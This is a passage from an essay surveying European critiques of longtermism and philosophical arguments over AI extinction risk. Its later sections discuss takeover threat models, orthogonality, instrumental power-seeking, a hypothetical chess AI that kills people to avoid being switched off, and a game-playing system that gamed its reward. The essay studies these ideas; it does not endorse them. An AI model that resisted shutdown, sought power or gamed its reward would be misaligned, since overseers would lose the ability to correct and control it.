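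In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, published the same year, he and Adorno argue that people set out to control nature so that they would no longer fear it, and had to control themselves and each other to do so. They illustrate this with Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. He has himself tied to the mast so that he can hear the song but not follow it, and he stops his rowers' ears with wax so that they hear nothing and keep rowing. Horkheimer and Adorno think that a society that accepts only what it can calculate ends up obeying its own machinery as blindly as people once obeyed the gods.

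Longtermists don't fit this description perfectly, because they argue a great deal about ends. MacAskill, for example, devotes a chapter to whether it is good to create more happy people. Horkheimer's term does fit what they do after settling on an end. They treat bednets, careers and research grants all as means and rank them by expected yield. Diéguez makes a similar complaint about Silicon Valley, drawing on José Ortega y Gasset, who thought that the overgrowth of technology had left people unsure what to want. Diéguez asks why companies try so hard to be first with a general AI, and whether it is worth the energy it takes.

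Critics who call longtermism an ideology usually combine three claims, which need different evidence:

- *The funding claim* is that longtermism has spread because it serves the people who pay for it. A critic needs evidence that the donors benefit, and that their money affected what researchers concluded or published.
- *The method claim* is that people who add up welfare from no particular point of view can't recognise institutions as causes of harm. A single longtermist who uses the method and does recognise them would refute it.
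- *The progress claim* is that the longtermist picture of a better future repeats old forms of domination. A historical resemblance isn't enough to support it. The critic has to show that the domination follows from the argument itself and not just from the opinions of some people who accept it.

### Who pays for longtermism

Some of the published evidence for the funding claim is wrong. *Philosophy Against the Present* puts the committed funding of MacAskill's Centre for Effective Altruism at $46 billion. According to Crary's notes to *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, that was a 2021 estimate of pledges to effective altruism as a whole, and MacAskill gave a figure of $30 billion in 2022. FTX's Future Fund had committed $14 million to the Centre.

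Crary teaches in New York but has often made her case in Europe. In *This House Believes that Modern Philanthropy is a Tool for Reputation Laundering*, a speech at the Oxford Union, Crary (2026) grouped AI companies that claim to safeguard humanity with oil companies that save polar bears. Six weeks later, she listed some of the people who finance longtermist institutes in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (Crary, 2026), a lecture at the Delft University of Technology's campus in The Hague. She reported that the Future of Life Institute received $14 million from Musk and $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

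These figures show that rich technologists fund the work, but not what they get in return. Buterin made his fortune in cryptocurrency, and the institute he supported published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. His $650 million donation would have been a poor way to shield the AI industry from criticism.

Nosthoff and Maschewski (2025) argue in *Politik der dunklen Aufklärung* that Musk, Altman and others warned of extinction less to bring about regulation than to create a myth about the almost magical power of AI. Diéguez also suspects that the warnings are a marketing strategy. He asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether the executives were sincere. The reply, which he thought was good, was that many of them may really be terrified and that the same rhetoric helps them attract capital. Neither his suspicion nor Gemini's reply is evidence of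 the executives' motives.

Companies' behavior when lawmakers take the warnings seriously is better evidence. In June 2023, a few weeks after Altman signed the extinction statement, *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to loosen the planned AI Act. The lobbying counts against OpenAI, but hardly against philosophers in Oxford who had no product to sell.

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary calls the story about money "correct as far as it goes" but "desperately incomplete", and she accepts that many donors and researchers are sincere. Her main charge is that longtermism lets a billionaire see himself as humanity's rescuer instead of asking whether the system that made him rich is unjust. That would make longtermism an ideology in Adorno's sense, even if its supporters are sincere.

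In the Hague lecture, Crary also disputes the usual history, in which effective altruists began with poverty and their arguments later led them to focus on the far future. She argues that the interest in the future came first. Bostrom took part in a transhumanist email list as a graduate student and published a utilitarian case for putting existential risk first in 2003. Ord was working with him by 2006. Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009, and MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017. If Crary is right, some longtermists had their conclusion before they had much of the argument, and people in that position tend to examine their premises less critically. But this is not a reason to reject the argument, since mathematicians often believe a theorem years before they can prove it.

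Funding can also distort a field even when every paper in it is honest, if nobody pays for papers on the other side. The most direct evidence comes from Cremer and Kemp, who worked at two institutes for the study of existential risk. *Philosophy Against the Present* notes that they still considered themselves longtermists. They argued that a small, unrepresentative group was shaping decisions about everyone's future, and they proposed democratic checks. Cremer later reported that colleagues had warned them the paper might cost them funding. The pressure seems to have been real, but it didn't stop criticism from inside the field. Cremer and Kemp published the paper anyway, and Thorstad, one of the most damaging critics of longtermist calculations, edited *Essays on Longtermism* with Greaves.

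Crary also objects to large foundations in general. She argues that tax exemptions let donors decide how to spend money that voters would otherwise have controlled. Her fellow guest in The Hague, the Belgian-born philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, is known for limitarianism, the view that nobody should own more than a certain amount. One of her published reasons is that great fortunes buy political power. On that view, anyone rich enough to found a field of research is too rich, whatever the field. Both objections would also apply to a billionaire who gave everything to malaria control, so neither bears on whether AI risk should take priority.

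### What a calculation can miss

Critics objected to effective altruism's method before they raised the same objection to longtermism. In 2015 the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Iason Gabriel published early versions of what became the "institutional critique". They objected that effective altruists assess single measures, such as a vaccine or a school programme, and neglect the political causes of poverty.

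Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer replied that nothing prevents an effective altruist from evaluating a protest movement too, with the qualitative methods of sociologists if necessary. Crary rejects this reply in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

- To add up good across countries, species and centuries, you need a measure of welfare that applies from no particular viewpoint.
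- You can recognise a structural injustice only if you know its history and how it works.
- So people who rely on that measure won't recognise structural injustices.
- So their recommendations will leave these injustices in place, and may strengthen them, since such injustices survive partly by staying hidden.

Suppose an agency compares two ways of helping sick miners, masks and a clinic. It can work out which saves more lives per dollar. But the miners may work there because a colonial government gave their families' land to the company, and the comparison leaves that out. The agency can't assess a union organiser's demand for the land back as if it were another treatment for lung disease.

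Recognising an injustice plausibly takes historical knowledge, but an effective altruist can read history before calculating, as Sebo and Singer more or less say. To reach her conclusion, Crary needs the stronger premise that the injustice is lost when someone converts it into welfare, however much they knew beforehand.

Crary's best evidence is about climate change. She finds that MacAskill and Ord discuss clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements to cut emissions, all of which leave the economic system as it is. MacAskill does call for systemic change and says that companies like Shell need to go out of business. Crary dismisses this as empty rhetoric because MacAskill then recommends donating to effective charities. That may be fair, but he can evidently recognise an institution that causes harm. Her evidence shows that he doesn't follow up on what he recognises, which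 is a weaker charge than failing to recognise it.

*What We Owe the Past*, by James Kent and Michael Lazarus, who teach in Melbourne, criticizes MacAskill's account of how Britain abolished slavery. MacAskill devotes a long chapter to abolition to show that people can change a society's values, and he rejects the historian Eric Williams's thesis that slavery ended because it was no longer profitable. Kent and Lazarus object that he cites Robin Blackburn's research against Williams, although Blackburn called his findings consistent with the strong version of the thesis. They also object that MacAskill's portrait of the Quaker abolitionist Benjamin Lay leaves out a point made in the biography he relies on, that Lay fought slavery as part of a wider revolt against the values of the marketplace. They report that the word "capitalism" appears in MacAskill's book only in the title of Williams's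 book.

These are good criticisms of one longtermist's history, but another longtermist could put the economics back in.

### A longtermist case against capitalism

In *Capitalism and the very long term*, Nikhil Venkatesh (2025) argues that anyone who shares Greaves and MacAskill's concern for long-term welfare has reason to oppose capitalism. Ten years earlier, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan had suggested that effective altruism might turn out to support anti-capitalist revolution, and a forum post presenting Venkatesh's paper opens with her remark.

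Venkatesh defines capitalism as the economic structure in which private owners, or people acting for them, make most decisions about production under the pressure of market competition. An economy can therefore be more or less capitalist. His argument is roughly:

- People who don't exist yet can't buy or sell anything, so prices don't reflect their interests.
- Much of what would help them, such as a lower risk of extinction, benefits everyone whether or not they pay, so companies have little incentive to provide it.
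- Investors discount future returns at rates that are too high for anyone who cares about the distant future.
- So a capitalist economy invests too little in long-term welfare.

At an illustrative discount rate of 5% a year, a loss of $100 million a century from now counts as about $760,000 today, so a company that reasons this way won't spend $1 million to prevent it. The argument also applies to AI developers. A developer that delays a product for a year of safety tests pays for the whole delay, while most of the people who benefit from the lower risk are not its customers, and many are not alive yet.

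Venkatesh is fairly confident of the weaker conclusion, that we should make the economy less capitalist, for example by taxing harm to outsiders and subsidizing public goods. He is less confident that we should replace capitalism with a system in which private owners no longer predominate. His argument for replacing it is that capitalists are a powerful elite who may block the taxes and subsidies as long as the system keeps them powerful.

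Most economists already favour taxes or regulation where markets fail, and few would call themselves anticapitalists. Venkatesh treats capitalism as a matter of degree, so even a carbon tax is a small anticapitalist measure, and his weaker conclusion is less radical than it sounds. Part of this dispute is about the word "capitalism", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts among the most ill-defined keywords in the social sciences. *Ethics of the Far Future*, a reply in a student journal, goes further and denies that capitalism systematically neglects future people.

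Historical evidence also counts against the stronger conclusion. The Soviet Union had few private owners, yet it drained most of the Aral Sea and ran a huge secret biological weapons programme. Governments, not companies, decided to build the world's nuclear arsenals. Venkatesh could answer that other non-capitalist systems would do better, but then private ownership is only one of several causes of recklessness.

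Even so, his article refutes the claim about method as Crary states it. Like Greaves and MacAskill, he starts from welfare over the very long run, and he identifies an economic structure as a cause of harm. He even describes how a powerful class can protect that structure.

Crary can fall back on the narrower claim that a calculation of welfare can show that an institution does damage, but not that it wrongs anybody. The movements Crary has in mind mostly protest against wrongs. The miners whose families lost their land have a complaint that doesn't depend on whether returning it would make anyone better off in the year 3000. Venkatesh faults capitalism because it produces too little welfare in the long run, but if forced labour made humanity's survival more likely, the same calculation could support it. Longtermists can add rights to their theory, and Greaves and MacAskill's argument for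 non-utilitarians leaves room for them, but they can't derive those rights from a calculation of welfare.

Venkatesh also writes that longtermists have typically defended capitalism or stayed silent about it. This supports the funding claim better than any list of donors would, though perhaps not intentionally. If longtermists' own premises count against capitalism, their dependence on billionaires could explain the silence. A more innocent explanation is that longtermists look for causes where a little extra money makes a difference, and a donor with $100 can hardly replace an economic system.

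We can test these explanations by looking at whether longtermists support smaller reforms that would cost technology companies money. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received money from the largest longtermist foundation, co-sponsored a Californian bill that would have let the state sue developers of the most powerful AI systems over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. This is one case, but it favours the innocent explanation.

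### Counter-enlightenment in Silicon Valley

Nosthoff, who teaches the ethics of digitalisation in Oldenburg, and Maschewski, a media scholar, start from Horkheimer and Adorno's warning that enlightenment can turn back into myth. They cite the psychologist Steven Pinker as an example of naive confidence. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argued that reason and science have made people richer and freer, and dismissed fears of a robot uprising. Bill Gates called it his favourite book, though he thought Pinker dismissed those fears too quickly. Nosthoff and Maschewski argue that Silicon Valley's optimism has since turned darker.

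One result is the neoreactionary movement, which wants technological progress without democracy. The British philosopher Nick Land named it the "Dark Enlightenment". The American programmer Curtis Yarvin wants to run the state like a company under a "CEO-king", and in 2012 he proposed retiring all government employees. Nosthoff and Maschewski see the same idea in the mass dismissals at the Department of Government Efficiency, which Musk led until May 2025.

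They treat longtermism as a separate movement that overlaps with this one. They complain that longtermists base political advice on science fiction, and that even the most irrational scenarios come to look mathematically probable. The calculation makes such scenarios look important rather than probable, so the second complaint restates the objection to fanaticism.

Their more original point is that longtermism gives people who want to escape democratic government a moral reason to leave, because according to longtermists humanity must settle other planets to survive. The terms of service for Musk's satellite network Starlink once described Mars as a "free planet" over which no government on Earth had authority. Yarvin has called himself a longtermist.

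Nosthoff and Maschewski's criticism fits Musk better than it fits Bostrom. They say that Bostrom wants to accelerate technology, but in "Astronomical Waste", an essay they quote, he concludes nearly the opposite, arguing that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A colony on Mars would also be poor protection against a hostile superintelligence, which could presumably get there too.

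The critics have better evidence in Bostrom's later work on the "vulnerable world". He considers a "high-tech panopticon", a worldwide system of AI surveillance that would stop anyone from using a technology that could devastate civilisation. Here the control of people does follow from the argument, because if any one person could cause such destruction, preventing it would require watching everyone. Bostrom recognises the danger of totalitarianism and does not simply recommend the system. But Cremer and Kemp's warning that risk prevention could severely restrict freedom applies directly to this case, and would apply to Jonas as well.

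Other European authors criticise the same companies without relying on a critique of longtermism. Nosthoff and Maschewski cite the French economist Cédric Durand for the word "technofeudal", and a 2025 book by Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher in Osnabrück, for the interplay of AI and fascism. In *Technofascism*, the Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2026) likewise sees striking resemblances between historical fascism and the forms of control that digital technologies have introduced. Both a longtermist who fears a permanent dictatorship and someone who rejects every premise of the longtermist argument could agree with these criticisms.

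### Religious hopes and eugenic fears

Diéguez traces these visions to Christian hopes of redemption. He relies on the historian David Noble, who argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western enthusiasm for technology has roots in those hopes, most visibly in the United States. In the current version, a superintelligence either destroys us or carries a few of us into a posthuman life. Diéguez retells a 2025 magazine report of a gathering in a San Francisco mansion where engineers, investors and philosophers discussed the end of humanity. One guest proposed building a superintelligence that could learn to do good, so that we would at least leave a moral heir. Diéguez asks why we should care whether whatever exists after us shares our idea of the good.

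People use the same religious images for opposite purposes. Thiel expects the Antichrist to come to power by exploiting fear of technology, probably through a world government that regulates technology. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop companies from building a superintelligence, which is close to what Thiel dreads. Diéguez points out that Thiel also spreads talk of Armageddon while his company Palantir sells security to governments. The religious form of a warning is therefore little evidence of what the speaker wants, and no evidence of whether the danger is real.

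Fritz's historical argument is about eugenics. He draws on a history of the idea of human extinction, *X-Risk* (2020), by Thomas Moynihan of Bostrom's institute in Oxford. After Darwin, people understood that species regularly die out and that ours might too. Fritz argues that eugenicists were among the first to promise to save humanity from this fate, by guiding its evolution, and he thinks Moynihan leaves this out. The biologist Julian Huxley, who proposed the term "transhumanism" in 1957, believed that humanity would gradually destroy itself without eugenics. Bostrom's 2002 survey of existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children.

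Bostrom raised this possibility mainly to dismiss it, noting that IQ scores had been rising and that human evolution is too slow to matter before other developments overtake it. But the idea involves ranking people by their usefulness to the future, as Beckstead did when he compared lives in rich and poor countries. Crary adds that Bostrom apologised in January 2023 for a racist email from the 1990s, and she considers the apology itself racist.

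Fritz concludes only that this history should make people think about the politics of saving humanity. That seems right, since governments sterilised hundreds of thousands of people against their will in the name of later generations. This history closely parallels proposals to breed or engineer better people, but it has little in common with proposals that companies test their software before releasing it.

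### Benjamin and Adorno on progress and catastrophe

Near the end of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill mentions the Aymara language of the Andes, whose speakers describe the past as in front of them and the future as behind them. He suggests that we should plan as if we were walking backwards into unknown terrain. Kent and Lazarus point out that Adorno's friend Walter Benjamin used almost the same image in 1940. Benjamin's angel of history faces the past and sees a single catastrophe that keeps piling up wreckage. The angel would like to stay and repair what is broken, but a storm, which Benjamin says is what we call progress, drives him backwards into the future.

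Benjamin was attacking people who take progress for granted and forget its victims, and Kent and Lazarus think MacAskill is one of them. They call him a determinist, which is hard to square with his statement that progress is not inevitable. They are more convincing when they say he assumes that political and economic relations will stay much as they are today. He imagines a good future as one in which everyone lives like the happiest people in today's richest countries. Kent and Lazarus would rather look to the past for freer ways of living that people fought for and lost.

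Kent and Lazarus also use lectures Adorno gave in 1963, in which he complained about moralists who constantly ask people what they are going to do and leave them no time to reflect. He concluded that there can be no ethics in "the administered world". Kent and Lazarus say MacAskill turns ethics into a kind of personal administration, a matter of whom to vote for and which charity to support. An effective altruist can answer that a child needs a bednet this year, and that many children will die if people wait for a better society before they help. This is a strong answer, but a longtermist who gives to AI safety instead can't use it.

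Fritz opens his conclusion with Adorno's sentence "Progress occurs where it ends", from the essay "Progress". Following the philosopher Ray Brassier, he takes it to mean that people can free themselves once they overcome progress as a form of domination. He sees this domination in plans to settle space, and adds that longtermists think of progress only as technological. MacAskill's chapter on the abolition of slavery is a counterexample to the second claim.

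Another passage in the same essay, which Fritz doesn't quote, is closer to the longtermists' view. Adorno writes there that the way people have organised society now threatens humanity's survival. He argues that progress has come to depend on averting total disaster, and that everything else about progress has to form around that task. He was writing in the early 1960s, under the threat of nuclear war. His view is a version of the priority claim, but it concerns catastrophe in general rather than AI and doesn't require an estimate of future lives. Benjamin's theses give another reason to prevent extinction. He thought every generation has a weak power to redeem the hopes of earlier ones, and after an extinction nobody would be left to do so.

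Adorno thought only a humanity that had learned to govern itself could avert the disaster, and that experts couldn't do it on behalf of a society that stayed as it was. He thought the same change would end hunger, since the technical means to feed everyone already existed. He therefore saw preventing extinction and helping the poor as parts of one political task, not as competitors for the same money. But if a catastrophe could come within ten years, people will have to prevent it with the governments and companies that exist now, and Adorno's essay offers little guidance on how to do that.

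## Whether the critics reject the danger from AI or only the argument for it

Most European critics of longtermism object to how longtermists reason, and some, such as Crary and Fritz, also ask whose interests the reasoning serves. Few say whether AI could kill everyone, so a government could accept all their objections to adding up future lives and still not know whether to worry about AI.

It would learn more from critics who address P4, the claim that AI poses a real risk of human extinction this century. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard argument for this claim is unsound. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people. (The philosopher Vincent Müller, Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch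 and the theologian Julian Müller are three different people.)

The table shows where seven critics stand, with the argument or passage behind each entry.

| Critic | Risk claim | Priority claim | Expected-value justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torres, 2023 interview | Not addressed | Rejects it: it draws attention away from people who are poor or threatened now | Rejects it: it treats persons as containers for value |
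| Julian Müller | Doubts it: it lacks the scientific certainty that exists about climate change | Rejects it: longtermists play down the climate crisis | Rejects it: it turns an uncertain future into an expected one |
| Hicks and Janus | Doubt it: Ord's estimates have no methodology behind them | Reject it: possible future benefits shouldn't come before people alive today | Reject it: it resembles giving in to Pascal's mugger |
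| Moreno | Takes it as given: misaligned AI would affect all later generations together | Leaves it open: work against extinction is justified where the chance of success is high | Rejects it: claims of different people don't add up |
| Riedener | Grants it: the United States should probably spend more on AI safety | Accepts it up to a point, after which people alive today come first | Rejects the strong version: we have less reason to care about lives we can't understand |
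| Loi and colleagues | Accept it in general terms: they take long-term risks "seriously" | Reject it: AI's present harms "demand urgent governance" | Reject it: it hides ignorance behind precise numbers |
| Müller and Cannon | Reject the standard argument for it, but think badly designed AI may be a "catastrophic risk" | Not addressed: they call the risk "worth investigating" but don't rank it | Not addressed: they mention a "very large utility loss" but no future lives |

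None of the seven critics says that AI is harmless. Julian Müller comes closest, as do Hicks and Janus, but they argue that the evidence is thin, which leaves the question open. The critics also disagree about spending. Riedener would spend more on AI safety and Hicks and Janus probably wouldn't, although the last column makes most of the critics look as if they agree.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

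The standard argument for the danger, as Müller and Cannon reconstruct it, runs roughly like this:

- AI may well become superintelligent, and people would then lose control of it.
- An AI of any intelligence could have any goal.
- So a superintelligent AI could have a goal that leads to our extinction, and nobody could stop it.

Bostrom calls the second step the "orthogonality thesis". In his best-known example, a brilliant machine whose goal is to make paperclips turns everything into them, including us.

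Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each, so the conclusion doesn't follow from them. In the premise about losing control, it means *general* intelligence, the kind people have, but much more of it. In the premise about goals, it means *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to an end that somebody has already set.

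They then check whether the argument works if "intelligence" has a single meaning throughout, such as general intelligence. People think about their goals and sometimes change them. Someone raised to count grains of sand could one day ask whether this was worth doing. A machine that surpasses us in every field should be able to ask the same question, so a defender needs a new argument that the machine's goal might be anything at all.

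Now suppose the argument is about instrumental intelligence. Programs such as AlphaZero already play chess and Go far better than any person, but they threaten nobody because they deal only with the board. People who warn about AI imagine a chess program that works out that it can't win if somebody switches it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Such a program no longer treats the chessboard as the whole problem. Müller and Cannon compare it to a general, who keeps asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war, whereas a foot soldier looks only for ways to carry out his orders. They see no reason why a machine that can widen its view like this would stop before considering whether winning at chess matters.

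A defender could add that no goal is better than any other, so the machine has no better goal to discover. Müller and Cannon reply that she must then say openly that extinction is bad only by her own standards. She could instead suppose that the machine sees what is right but isn't moved by it. They allow that this is possible but want an argument for it, and they point out that she would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis.

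They say that capable machines with purely instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people design or use them badly, so their conclusion is narrower than "AI is safe". They also admit that they may have made a mistake. In a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, one of them invited readers to look for one.

### Would a clever machine give up a bad goal?

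The Gothenburg mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Müller and Cannon two months later in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

Häggström grants that a paperclip machine could think about whether to protect ecosystems instead. But it would have to compare the two goals by the only standard it has at that moment, the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so the machine would keep its goal except in odd situations. In his example, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy the paperclip maker unless it switches to protecting ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain, if it does. The paperclip maker then switches because doing so leads to more paperclips.

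Müller and Cannon list thoughts that they say a superhuman Go program couldn't have, such as that it is bad to kill everyone. Häggström answers that the program could consider this, just as it could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it needn't agree. If "bad" means "makes me win fewer games", killing everyone isn't bad, and a cleverer machine will see this more clearly. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments", the machine can work out that killing is bad without caring about it.

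The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't adopt a worthier goal than making paperclips. Häggström replied that if it did, making paperclips was never its final goal. Its real goal was to make paperclips until something worthier came along. This reply is true by definition, so it can't show that engineers will build a machine whose goal is so fixed. Häggström admits that it is somewhat circular.

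Häggström also says that Müller and Cannon can be right only if three things are true, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". There must be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent being must be able to learn them, and anyone who knows them must act on them. Häggström is sceptical, but he thinks we should give the Tall Order some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. If the risk is otherwise 10% and the Tall Order has a 30% chance of being true, a risk of 7% remains. Even if the Tall Order is true, the objective morality might not favour us. Häggström notes, following Bostrom, that if pleasure were all that mattered, a moral machine would have a reason to turn human bodies into something that feels more pleasure.

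Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Erlangen-Nürnberg, doubts that even the Tall Order would protect us. Some philosophers, known as internalists, hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling at least some motivation not to do it. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that this is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a professor lectures well on why stealing is wrong, but steals without any reluctance. Internalists can accept that such a professor could exist, but they say that she doesn't really judge stealing to be wrong. A machine could likewise explain why killing is wrong and then kill us, and Dung remarks that it would not be comforting to add that the machine hadn't really judged killing to be wrong.

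Dung also reports a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards moral realism and about 41% towards internalism. So at most about 41% leaned towards both of these parts of the Tall Order, and probably fewer, since realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

Dung's more practical argument is about reinforcement learning, in which engineers train an AI system to raise a score they choose. The system can become excellent at raising almost any score, however silly. One game-playing system learned to go round in circles indefinitely because this earned points. Intelligence and goals are independent in such systems, as Bostrom's thesis says. Dung leaves open whether this would still hold for a system that can handle the full range of real-world tasks, and whether systems trained in other ways have goals at all.

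I think Häggström and Dung are right about the logic. Müller and Cannon give good reasons to expect that a superintelligent machine could question its goals, but not to think that it must then adopt ours. Their case is stronger if they mean only that the standard argument takes a fixed, simple goal for granted.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad questions a common argument for expecting an AI takeover, that power helps with almost any goal, so machines with very different goals would all seek it. Thorstad accepts that power is useful. Money is useful to him too, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world. To support the risk claim, one therefore has to show that AI systems will be so badly misaligned that they accept the permanent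 subjection of humanity in exchange for more power. Showing that they will be misaligned isn't enough, because a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is also misaligned.

Thorstad doubts this partly because language models learn a great deal about human values from text. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. By Dung's distinction, though, the reply is better evidence of moral understanding than of motivation. To learn what such a system will do, we have to observe it when it has a task to finish and a forbidden shortcut is available.

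### Does danger require a mind?

The Jena philosopher Christoph Demmerling comes closest to rejecting the risk claim outright. In *Lacking consciousness and rationality*, Laudien's interview with him for the University of Jena's research magazine, he says that AI will become more powerful but will never be more than a tool. He sees no reason to fear that it will dominate the world, and thinks the idea comes mainly from deep-seated human fears.

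Better-known philosophers also deny that machines have minds like ours. Julian Nida-Rümelin and Nathalie Weidenfeld argue in *Digital Humanism* that software has no intentions and only simulates judgement. Markus Gabriel of Bonn holds in *The Meaning of Thought* that only living beings think and that a computer is at best a model of thinking. The French philosopher Daniel Andler, in a 2023 book on artificial and human intelligence, contrasts machines, which solve problems, with people, who have to cope with situations that nobody has yet formulated as problems. Luciano Floridi describes AI as a new form of agency without intelligence.

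AI could still be dangerous even if all of this is true. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up, because a faulty sensor reading indicated the plane was about to stall. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. The software counteracted the pilots' inputs without having a mind. Floridi's description, if it is right, explains how this can happen, since a system that acts without understanding can't recognize why it should stop.

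The argument for AI risk needs only a machine that acts *as if* it had a goal. Dung uses "goal" in this thin sense, where ascribing a goal to a system means describing a pattern in its behaviour. A chess program defends its king in this sense, and it can beat most people whether or not it wants anything. Bostrom defines superintelligence without mentioning consciousness, as Müller and Cannon themselves note.

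Saying that AI is only a tool does not help much either, because people can kill with tools. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe two ways AI might lead to extinction. A system might pursue its own goals, or people might cause the disaster by accident or on purpose, for instance with a new pathogen that an AI helped them design. They cite researchers who repurposed a drug-discovery program, which then generated thousands of possible chemical weapons. That is a long way from extinction, but it shows how a tool can make a few people more dangerous.

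Doubts about machine minds do count against the risk claim if a machine without understanding can't become capable enough to threaten us. Andler's contrast could support this, because taking over the world would involve many situations that nobody had defined in advance. But this is a prediction about what machines will be able to do, and new machines can prove it wrong. A philosopher who relies on it should say which tasks machines will remain unable to do.

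### What AlgorithmWatch accepts

AlgorithmWatch's position paper makes three main complaints about longtermists and others who talk about superintelligence. One is that they assume it will come and discuss only how to make it safe, although whether to build it is a political choice. Loi and colleagues quote MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who write that the "effective cognitive labor" of AI models grows more than twentyfold every year, and that only an abrupt end to current trends would let business go on as usual.

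This complaint fits an executive who announces when his company will have built artificial general intelligence, but it is a rather poor fit for many people who fear extinction. The position paper gives a 2023 article by Yudkowsky as an example of the pessimistic kind of determinism, but in it he calls for a worldwide shutdown of AI development, which would be pointless if he thought nothing could stop that development.

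Loi and colleagues also object to false precision. Much of this objection repeats the distinction between measured and guessed probabilities, but they also describe a path to the collapse of civilisation in which a government violates human rights, democracy decays, states stop cooperating, and then nobody can deal with the next great danger. They consider this path about as plausible as misaligned AI, and think longtermists neglect it because it has more steps and is harder to model. They concede that confirming such a bias would take empirical research. A longtermist could accept the whole point and give more money to the defence of democracy.

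Their third complaint is that a method focused on extinction is less neutral than it looks. It seems impartial because nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but dignity and justice are hard to put into the calculation, so they are outweighed without anyone having argued against them. The paper accepts that future people matter and that we should leave them a decent world. It also argues that work on present harms and work on long-term safety could inform each other if longtermists stopped treating unlikely extinctions as more important than anything else.

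AlgorithmWatch therefore clearly rejects the priority claim and the expected-value justification. Its view of the risk claim is less clear. The projects it lists all concern existing systems. They include assessing the effects of AI on fundamental rights, checking how language models handle misinformation before German and Swiss elections, and reporting on data centres and the people who train AI. AlgorithmWatch also promises "robust guardrails for the uncertain future" but doesn't describe any. Near the end of the paper, it says that what is at stake is "not whether humanity survives an abstract future intelligence", which is hard to reconcile with taking long-term risks seriously.

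A more generous reading is that the same institutions would help with both present harms and future dangers. An authority with the power to inspect a company's hiring software has staff, legal powers and habits that it could later use on more dangerous systems. This is a reasonable bet if those systems are decades away, but if they are a few years away, somebody also has to work out what the inspectors should look for.

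### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics say that talk of extinction does harm in itself, because it draws attention away from biased algorithms, misinformation and lost privacy. Swoboda and colleagues, a group led from the University of Leuven, reconstruct this "distraction argument" from newspapers and blogs:

- Talk of extinction increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate the debate, lets companies turn the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to make laws for future systems.
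- If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
- So it distracts from the harm AI does today.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, and it also made more people worry about extinction. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they did so by playing down dangers. Companies also have to deal with present harms because these damage their brands. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures, the chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. In 2024 the governor of California signed several laws on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed the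 bill on catastrophic harm.

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they allow for some distraction where measures compete. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

Their examples show that politicians and companies can attend to present harms while people talk about extinction, but not how much attention these harms would otherwise have got. A 2023 blog post they rely on doesn't show this either. It found that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady and that organisations in the field had kept their funding. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so readers may want evidence from people with less at stake.

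In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, published three survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe but not less about present harms, which remained the bigger worry.

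This is good evidence against the claim that ordinary people can only worry about one thing at a time. But the experiments didn't measure how lawmakers spend their time or how foundations spend their money. AlgorithmWatch points out that the foundation Open Philanthropy put $336 million into AI safety research, and that money can't also be spent on something else. To show that this funding is a distraction, a critic would need evidence that the donors would otherwise have paid for work on bias or privacy, and they seem more likely to have paid for bednets.

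### Human mistakes and off switches

Swoboda and colleagues examine two more arguments that are common in the press. One is the "argument from human frailty", according to which AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, ignorant or malicious. Its proponents say we have good reasons to guard against these failings anyway, so we needn't spend much on scenarios in which machines take over.

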